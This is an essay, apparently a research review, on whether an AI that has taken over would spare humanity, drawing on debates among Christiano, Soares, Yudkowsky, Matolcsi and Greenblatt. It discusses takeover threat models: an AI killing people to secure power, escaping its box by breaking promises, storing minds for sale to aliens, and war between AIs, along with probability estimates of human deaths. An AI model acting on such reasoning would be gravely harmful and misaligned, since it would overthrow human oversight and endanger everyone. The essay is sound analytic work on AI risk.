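Letting Earth keep its full sunlight is also harder than leaving a hole in a shell. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, works from a 2013 design by Armstrong and Sandberg, in which machines turn about half of Mercury into mirrors that orbit the Sun at Mercury's distance. Each batch of mirrors powers the construction of the next, so most of the work happens near the end. Over the 31 years of construction, Earth's sunlight barely changes for the first 27, falls by a few per cent in the 28th, and then disappears almost entirely. Nobody has built machines like these, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) urges people to think harder about what building a Dyson sphere would take.

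The mirrors circle the Sun much faster than Earth does, so no fixed hole can stay in front of Earth. The AI could leave a whole band empty, which Drescher estimates would sacrifice 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, about 100,000 times as much as the hole. Or it could fit the mirrors with engines to move them out of Earth's light, which would bring the loss back to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ but add weight and construction time. Either way, failed mirrors will drift into Earth's light unless the AI keeps clearing them away, so it would need a lasting reason to spare Earth.

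These figures treat the Sun as a point. It is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so letting light from its whole disc reach Earth requires a gap about 850,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance. A gap of that size takes up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm if it moves with Earth, while an empty band around the whole swarm takes up about 0.7%. More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth, but the AI would have to build those too.

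To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to point its radiators away from the planet as well as leave a gap for sunlight. In Drescher's swarm, two-thirds of the captured light becomes waste heat, which leaves as infrared radiation. If it left evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about two-thirds as much energy from the swarm as it now gets from the Sun. With a gap, that energy would add to ordinary sunlight and warm the planet by more than 30°C. Without a gap, the infrared would keep Earth from cooling as far as Drescher expects, but the average temperature would still be well below freezing, and plants can't use infrared to grow.

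### Why a low price doesn't ensure survival

An indifferent AI won't make even this small a sacrifice. A very weak motive could decide whether an AI spares humans, but Christiano notes in a comment on Soares's post that it could do so either way. An AI would lose as little by acting on a slight wish for humans to die as by acting on a slight wish for them to live.

Christiano thinks an indifferent AI might kill everyone for resources, but he considers three other causes of death likelier. War between AIs is at the top of his list. If all the AIs take a few days longer to develop, they lose almost nothing, but an AI that is a few days ahead of its enemy could end up with a much larger share of everything. An AI at war might therefore strip Earth to gain those few days, even though the lead would be worthless in peacetime.

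People could also die during the takeover, while the AIs were still weak. A weak AI might threaten to kill people and then carry out the threat, or have no way to make them harmless except killing them. Some AIs might also want things incompatible with human survival. An AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to colonize space to accept even a month's delay, or not like humans very much.

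Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the cause of human deaths that Christiano considers most likely becomes less likely, and human survival depends more on whether the winning AI cares about humans at all.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that much of the downside of sparing people was the risk to the AI's victory. In each extra year spent working around humans, someone could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could strike. Matolcsi agreed that a takeover could be very violent, but he couldn't see why it would require hunting down everyone in Argentina.

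### Bargains without contact

An AI with no reason of its own to spare Earth might do so if someone offered it something in return. Some of the proposed trading partners could never exchange a message with it, because they are too far away or in separate worlds.

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other will do. Two civilizations out of contact could each build something the other values, if each could work out that the other would do so only in return. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires less detailed prediction. In a very large universe, many distant agents probably reason much as you do, so your decision to help others is evidence that they will also help, which leaves all of you better off. Christiano thinks ECL would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any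 evolved civilization. Soares said ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely.

In a 2022 post on decision theory, Soares argued that no theory of rational choice would make an AI generous. Under the theories he favours, an agent considers that others may already have predicted its choice and acted on the prediction. Such agents can cooperate where others can't, but only to get more of what they want.

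Suppose people offer to let an AI out of its box if it promises to give them half the universe. The AI gains by keeping its promise only if they would have refused to release an AI that would break it. If they can't read its mind well enough to tell the difference, they will release a dishonest AI as readily as an honest one, and the dishonest AI will end up with twice as much. People able to read an AI's mind that well could probably have built one that shared their values in the first place.

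Soares was also unconvinced by the idea of simulating the AI later and rewarding its copies for good behaviour. If humans use their half of the universe to give back 1% of the total, the AI ends up with 51% when it could have had everything. If they threaten its copies instead, he expects the AI to ignore the threats, because giving in would attract more.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi accepts most of this but thinks Soares overlooked a better bargain, in which the AI's reward comes from worlds where humans succeed. Versions of the idea go back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds an AI that shares its values and settles much of the universe, it should run many simulations of societies on the verge of building AI, realistic enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over.

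The humans watch what this AI does and give it ten planets in the real universe if it meets their conditions. If it doesn't, it can expect at best a server to run on. The AI has to stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs but otherwise leave people unharmed. Before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it also has to rewrite itself so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.

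An AI that had just taken over the real Earth couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in one. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if it isn't, so an AI that wants as many planets as possible should comply if

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

or in other words if *p* is more than 1/11, about 9%. It would later become more confident that its world was real, but by then it would have rewritten itself.

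Despite the title, Matolcsi doesn't regard this as a trick, because people in lucky worlds give up planets to save people in unlucky ones. He admits it's a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximize total good, but he would still accept it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

Commenters doubted that anyone could ensure such a promise was kept. One said that future people would ignore it, as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend any fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that people would usually keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune on action figures. Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore the offer. Matolcsi replied that the simulations take few resources compared with the prizes, and that the AI would have to offer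 larger prizes than humans did.

### What the survivors could afford

Soares replied under Matolcsi's post that the simulations added nothing, because an AI that cares about the universe beyond its own senses will act the same however many copies of it someone runs. Matolcsi agreed that this holds for an ideal reasoner but thought the first AI to take over might not be one. Without the simulations, surviving humans would be offering resources to save doomed ones, and Soares doubted they would have enough.

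Suppose humans control a fraction *q* of the worlds like this one and AIs control the rest, and that sparing humans costs an AI a fraction *c* of its universe. If the AI values resources equally in every world, the survivors have to spend a fraction *f* of theirs, where

*f* > *c*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

The cost of a year's delay, *c*, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If *q* is 10%, then *f* is about two billionths. If *q* is one in a billion, *f* is 20%, and if *q* is much smaller, the survivors can't pay for even a year.

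Soares thought *q* might be tiny. He relied on the many-worlds interpretation, in which reality splits into branches as quantum events turn out differently. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance because they don't know how hard the problem is, but that doesn't mean humans survive in 20% of branches, because nearly all the branches that start from today may end the same way. If survival required 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, *q* would be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², and the survivors would struggle to buy the losers even one star with everything they had.

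Matolcsi answered that if chance could make so little difference, Soares's own work couldn't make much either, and he would do better to buy malaria nets. In support, another commenter argued that a single quantum event decades ago could have decided whether someone as useful as Soares was born. If such a person lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, that event changed the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

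Soares replied that not knowing which outcome is fixed is reason enough to work on it. He granted that 75 coincidences would probably be plenty if they began 50 years ago, when they could still change who was born. But people in branches that split off that early would have a vast number of lost populations to rescue, and he thought they would have trouble telling which ones had existed.

Soares later withdrew that last objection. While the two were working out the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed, Matolcsi convinced him that the rescuers wouldn't need to guess. They could watch for real species in their own part of space and make the offer when one was about to release a hostile AI.

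Soares had also guessed that the survivors would prefer to spend their resources on something else. This baffled Matolcsi, because Soares warns people that AI will kill their children. Matolcsi thought that if promising one billionth of humanity's future resources could make those deaths much less likely, anyone who declined to promise it should admit that the children weren't their main concern.

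### Humans in storage

After his concession, Soares still thought that the scheme amounted to a sale to aliens. In the scheme, the aliens hide and give the AI two stars if it gives its makers one. They could instead show themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers the other. Soares had already granted that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay quoted Yudkowsky as sometimes mentioning the possibility of "being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later". Another compared humanity to an inherited art object that takes up a dollar's worth of space a year and is worth keeping if a buyer might turn up.

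Storing brain scans takes no sunlight and would probably delay the AI much less than preserving a living planet, so an AI that expected buyers but didn't know their tastes would have good reason to store scans. A buyer who wanted people left alive on Earth would have to offer enough in advance to make the AI prefer that. Matolcsi tries to do this by offering ten planets if the AI leaves people unharmed and only two if it kills them and runs copies of their minds.

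In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares counts being scanned and sold to aliens as death, because the AI would still destroy your body and the bodies of everyone you love. He compares what might come next to an afterlife, and notes that most people say they believe in one but still warn their friends about lethal dangers. One reader objected that putting humans in an alien zoo is much the same as leaving them alone and taking the rest of the universe. That may be true for someone who wakes up in the zoo, if a copy of a person is the same person, but Earth would still lose its sunlight.

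The buyers also might not be kind. Soares expects many bidders with their own purposes and few that are friendly to humanity, and some might alter people to suit their own preferences. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay argued similarly that, in acausal trade, those willing to pay for human survival would have to outweigh those who would pay for the opposite, by enough to make an uncertain bargain worthwhile for the AI.

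Outside payment would also do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed, but he concedes that this reduction is negligible compared with a better chance of winning the whole universe. He doesn't expect an AI to bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but if bombing the United States would bring it closer to ruling the world, he doesn't think the offer of ten planets would stop it.

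## Whether an AI would care slightly about humans

An AI that wanted people to live, even slightly, would not need anything in return for sparing them. In 2023 Soares argued in a post that an AI will have cosmopolitan values, roughly a wish for a rich future that includes many kinds of beings, only if its makers manage to give them to it. Christiano didn't dispute this in the comments, but he objected to the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms.

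Slight care is a willingness to spend a tiny share of one's resources on helping existing weaker beings get what they want. Christiano calls it "kindness", though he admits the word fits badly, and Soares prefers "pseudokindness". Caring about cows in this sense means caring about actual cows and what they want. Enjoying how they look isn't enough, since well-designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy that taste better than cows do.

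### From a millionth to a trillionth

Christiano argues from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He thinks they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist. People do kill cows, but not for arbitrarily small gains. One reader thought factory farming made this argument ridiculous. Another replied that most people would give up factory-farmed beef if they could get equally tasty steak at the same price without killing a cow. This reply is a guess about what people would do, but it makes the right comparison for an AI that would lose almost nothing by sparing humans.

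Human preferences are also a jumble that varies within and between people, and Christiano thinks a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to end up with some slight care. Suppose an AI has *n* independent preferences, each with a probability *p* of amounting to care for weaker beings. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand, this comes to 63%. If *p* is one in a trillion and *n* is still a thousand, it is about one in a billion. Messy preferences therefore help a lot if such care is merely uncommon, but hardly at all if it is extremely rare.

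Christiano adds that selection wouldn't remove this care, because a mind gives up almost nothing by using a trillionth of its resources to help others. He thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90% confident that AIs will use less than that. To be that confident, they would have to expect AIs to have a million times less of this care than humans do, and he sees no argument strong enough to support such confidence.

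A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion worried that, unless AIs learn to coordinate early, selection after training may wear away small traces of care over the generations, because AIs will build other AIs and the ones best at seizing resources will spread. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that any AI that wants power in the long run will do what secures it, whatever else it wants, and can act on its care later. He made an exception for an all-out race that boils the oceans, because keeping people alive would then take huge shelters, and a slightly caring AI might not be able to spare the resources for them.

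### Was human kindness an accident?

If human kindness is a fluke, it is little evidence about AIs. One version of this objection is that Christiano is like a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano agrees that this would be a fair complaint if he had noticed that humans like art and predicted that AIs would too. But he argues that he didn't choose the question to suit humans, because any species about to build a powerful AI will ask whether the AI will kill it, whether or not the species is kind.

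Yudkowsky has given about ten reasons why humans turned out kind, including that they needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly, and understood other people partly through empathy. Christiano reads him as giving aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs practically none. Christiano replies that nobody arranged for humans to have unusually many causes of kindness. If ten causes each contributed a little, other minds probably have causes of their own, and their total kindness should vary less from mind to mind than if it depended on a single cause.

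Most of the ten causes on Yudkowsky's list look as if each could produce some kindness without the others, in which case a longer list makes kindness more likely. Yudkowsky would be right that it makes kindness rarer if humans needed all ten at once. But an AI never lived in a tribe, so it may lack many of these causes together, and any care it has must come mainly from its own training.

Christiano thinks plenty of things in training could make an AI care slightly about humans. AIs learn by imitating humans, who are known to be kind, and being kind to humans is rewarded in training. Yudkowsky expects such pressures to produce odd by-products, much as evolution selected humans for eating well and reproducing, and humans went on to invent ice cream and condoms. Christiano finds this inconsistent because, on Yudkowsky's own account, weaker pressures gave humans a kindness that extends well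 beyond the situations that produced it. He grants in effect that humans are only one example and therefore weak evidence, but he considers guesses about which minds are likely to be even weaker evidence. He could accept a 50% chance, or somewhat lower, that an AI would care slightly about humans, but not a chance near zero.

Christiano did find one opposing argument compelling. The argument is that evolution shaped humans while they were fairly stupid, and if it had kept optimizing them as they grew smarter, they would eventually have become less kind. Developers do keep training AIs as they grow smarter. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he agrees that an AI will eventually lose its kindness after enough training on cases where it is a serious liability. Such cases may be rare for an assistant that answers questions but common for an AI that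 a company trains to make money.

### Help that ruins the helped

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI would do it in the right way. It might grant everyone's wishes within a small budget, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. Or it might satisfy a baby's preferences, and it's unclear whether the baby would then ever grow up.

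An AI that cared slightly about humans could use many standards for what they want, such as what they say they want, what their behaviour suggests, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls their "coherent extrapolated volition". Soares thinks only a narrow range of these standards turns out well. He suspects that an AI pursuing most of the others to the extreme wouldn't even keep people around.

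Soares also denies that humans care slightly about other beings in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He expects that humans who met a young alien species would likewise teach it about friendship rather than grant its wishes. In his view, humans want to reshape the beings they help, and an AI would reshape humans to suit its own tastes. He adds that even if satisfying human preferences took few resources, the AI might prefer a slightly different use of them.

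Christiano answered that when ordinary people try to help and find that the creatures hate it, they try something else. He imagined a weaker species debating whether the approaching humans will murder it. One member hopes that humans will let them keep a trillionth of the universe. Another says that humans will have such strong opinions about alien society that their help will be as bad as murder. Christiano found the second member's argument unconvincing because respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy, and humans can avoid killing a species without working out its ideal wishes.

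Soares replied that he was more worried about help the aliens would welcome than help they would hate. They might approve of every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. For example, teenagers often have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. But a commenter pointed out that a helper who fears doing this damage can leave the aliens alone and give them no new powers.

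That reply is especially strong for sunlight, because Earth already has it and the AI would only have to refrain from taking it. The wish not to die is also among the easiest human preferences to identify. Soares's examples show that an AI that cared slightly about people could easily fail to give them a good future, but they are weaker evidence that it would fail to keep them alive, unless its urge to improve humans is stronger than its respect for their objections.

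The exchange moved Soares slightly towards the view that a randomly chosen unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported giving this at least a one in a thousand chance, but didn't know what he would eventually conclude.

The amount of care also matters. Christiano said that a trillionth might leave people only as stored minds, but that at a billionth he didn't think humans had to die at all. Ord's estimate of how much of the reachable universe is lost through delay supports this distinction. Giving up a trillionth of it would allow a delay of less than two days, while giving up a billionth would allow five years.

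### What might not survive reflection

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer, "Not in the way that matters." Even if an AI picked up a wish for "free people getting what they want" and spent a billionth of the universe on it, they argue, its other wishes would still interfere. People who want to preserve nature might still edit out parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit humans.

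Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways an AI's wish to care for humans could go wrong. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might upload everyone into a simulation and then not intervene, letting the first person to master the environment become dictator until the stars die out. They offer these as illustrations and expect that nothing like this will get started. They mostly wouldn't expect such a wish to survive once a young AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

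In a comment on Soares's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" would remain a meaningful aim for a mind that kept refining its concepts. People once cared about the gods in the sky, but their descendants don't feel that they have callously abandoned the gods, because they no longer think the concept refers to anything. A superintelligence might come to regard "preferences" or "existing" in the same way, or prefer some idealized human to the living ones. Habryka thinks he might himself conclude that beings alive now deserve no special consideration.

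Christiano pointed out that this is a prediction about humans as much as about AIs, and he doesn't believe people would discard 99% of their care for existing beings if they had enough time to think. Greenblatt likewise expected most humans or aliens to still want to preserve those who objected to dying. Another commenter argued that an AI with some kindness would steer its development towards something recognizably kind. Habryka answered that the process would seem fine to the AI but horrifying to him, just as some people reason their way to moral theories that horrify others.

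Habryka is right that nobody can safely predict what a concept will become after that much thought, but unpredictability isn't a reason to expect almost no care. His gods analogy works because there were no gods to object, whereas humans would still be there and could tell the AI what they wanted.

### A quarter of a galaxy

A rich AI could value human survival and still decide against it because it valued other things more. A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) compared humans to apples. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the grocery money on apples, unless they get tired of peaches. An AI would likewise give Earth nothing unless it valued variety or cared less and less about each extra galaxy.

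At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars. An AI that valued humanity as much as a million stars would therefore let everyone die rather than wait a month, though it would spare them if it could reach only a million stars.

Greenblatt replied that he means a different sort of caring, in which an AI sets aside a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however much it has. He thinks humans often care this way, and expects that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes some human behaviour, and minds made up of many parts that bargain with one another, but thought it a bad fit in general for AIs that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. This seems to me the most serious gap in Christiano's case, because the universe is so large that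 sparing humans would take only a tiny share of its resources, yet that share would still be many stars.

Another commenter noted that an AI might care about a vast number of other things as much as it cared about humans, and not have room for all of them. A small wish about Earth could even be lethal to humans, such as a wish to make the planet as beautiful or productive as possible. Greenblatt agreed that such wishes might exist, but he thought an AI could usually act on them and still keep people alive elsewhere with few extra resources.

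### Worse than death

Wei Dai asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of its motivation devoted to caring for the weak couldn't also have a trillionth devoted to other human-like desires, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies or having arbitrary power over others. From a purely selfish point of view, Dai thought he might prefer an AI that killed everyone.

Christiano set spite aside in his original argument, and he accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. But he thinks training favours spite far less than evolution did, because an AI gains nothing from it. Dai suggested that spite could arise if developers trained AIs against one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice. The worry is hard to dismiss, because Christiano's point about messy preferences applies to cruel preferences too. His point gives a reason to think that an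 AI might not be indifferent to people, but no reason to think that it would leave them alone.

### What trained models suggest

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he reviewed the book, thinks that training gives AIs a better start than evolution gave humans. Humans had no concept of genes until recently, so evolution couldn't give them the goal of spreading their genes. AIs learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, from enormous amounts of human writing. He thinks this early understanding makes AIs more likely to care about those concepts, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. He also finds that good behaviour in current models carries over fairly well to new situations. He says that people who count Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the absence of more such incidents as evidence that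 it is easier.

Carlsmith still expects AI motives to be strange. He mainly argues that safety doesn't require exactly the right long-term goals, because an AI can be safe if it reliably refuses to go rogue. This is a reason to hope that no AI takes over, but it gives less reason for hope if one does, since that AI has already failed to refuse. He accepts that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong goals would leave a nearly worthless world, except when those goals put real weight on something exactly right. An AI's slight care for humans would have to fit that exception to prevent such an outcome.

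Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating suggest that good behaviour in models may also depend on their surroundings. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts on LessWrong, argues that when current AIs defy humans, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. Levin thinks that if AIs that take over are like this, some will act against humans even at great risk to themselves, and calculations about galaxies won't predict what they do.

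### Estimates of death after a takeover

Christiano wrote in 2023 that an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, whether through indifference, war between AIs, industrialization or deliberate killing. Soares thought that an AI caring slightly about humans wouldn't save them, but he wasn't sure whether he would put the probability above 90%. He hadn't tried to quantify it carefully, and he set aside the possibility that distant aliens would buy copies of humans.

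Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimates, in the post on the Redwood Research blog. He thought it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because outside parties would give them something in return, and about 70% likely that such a motive would exist and be enough. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. His definition of death includes uploading people or drastically changing them against their will, if they would object even on reflection.

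| Cause | Deaths on a large scale | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill or remake people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people, on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. Overall, he put the chance of extinction at about 25% and expected about half of all people to die.

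He later became more pessimistic in the comments, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and putting the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He now thought it only about 35% likely that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He was more optimistic about outside trade, which he thought 75% likely to give them a sufficient motive, as long as the AIs care about such trade and nobody offers more for something else.

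A reader of the Redwood Research post put the chance that an AI would itself care about humans at about 1%, reasoning that developers who could make an AI robustly care about humans could also prevent a takeover. Greenblatt answered a similar objection by saying that a small preference could arise without much effort, as it did in humans. An AI with that preference could still take over to get everything else it wanted.

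Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. He thinks outcomes in which about half survive are unlikely, because humans would resist and the AI would then either lose or kill the rest. He compares this to airliner crashes, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. This is a reasonable criticism of Greenblatt's middling outcomes, but it doesn't show which extreme is more likely once the AI has won.

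Christiano still finds his lower estimate alarming. He told Dai that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. In his original comment under Soares's post, he called allowing an AI takeover a serious and irreversible decision, and probably a mistake even if the takeover didn't kill billions of people.
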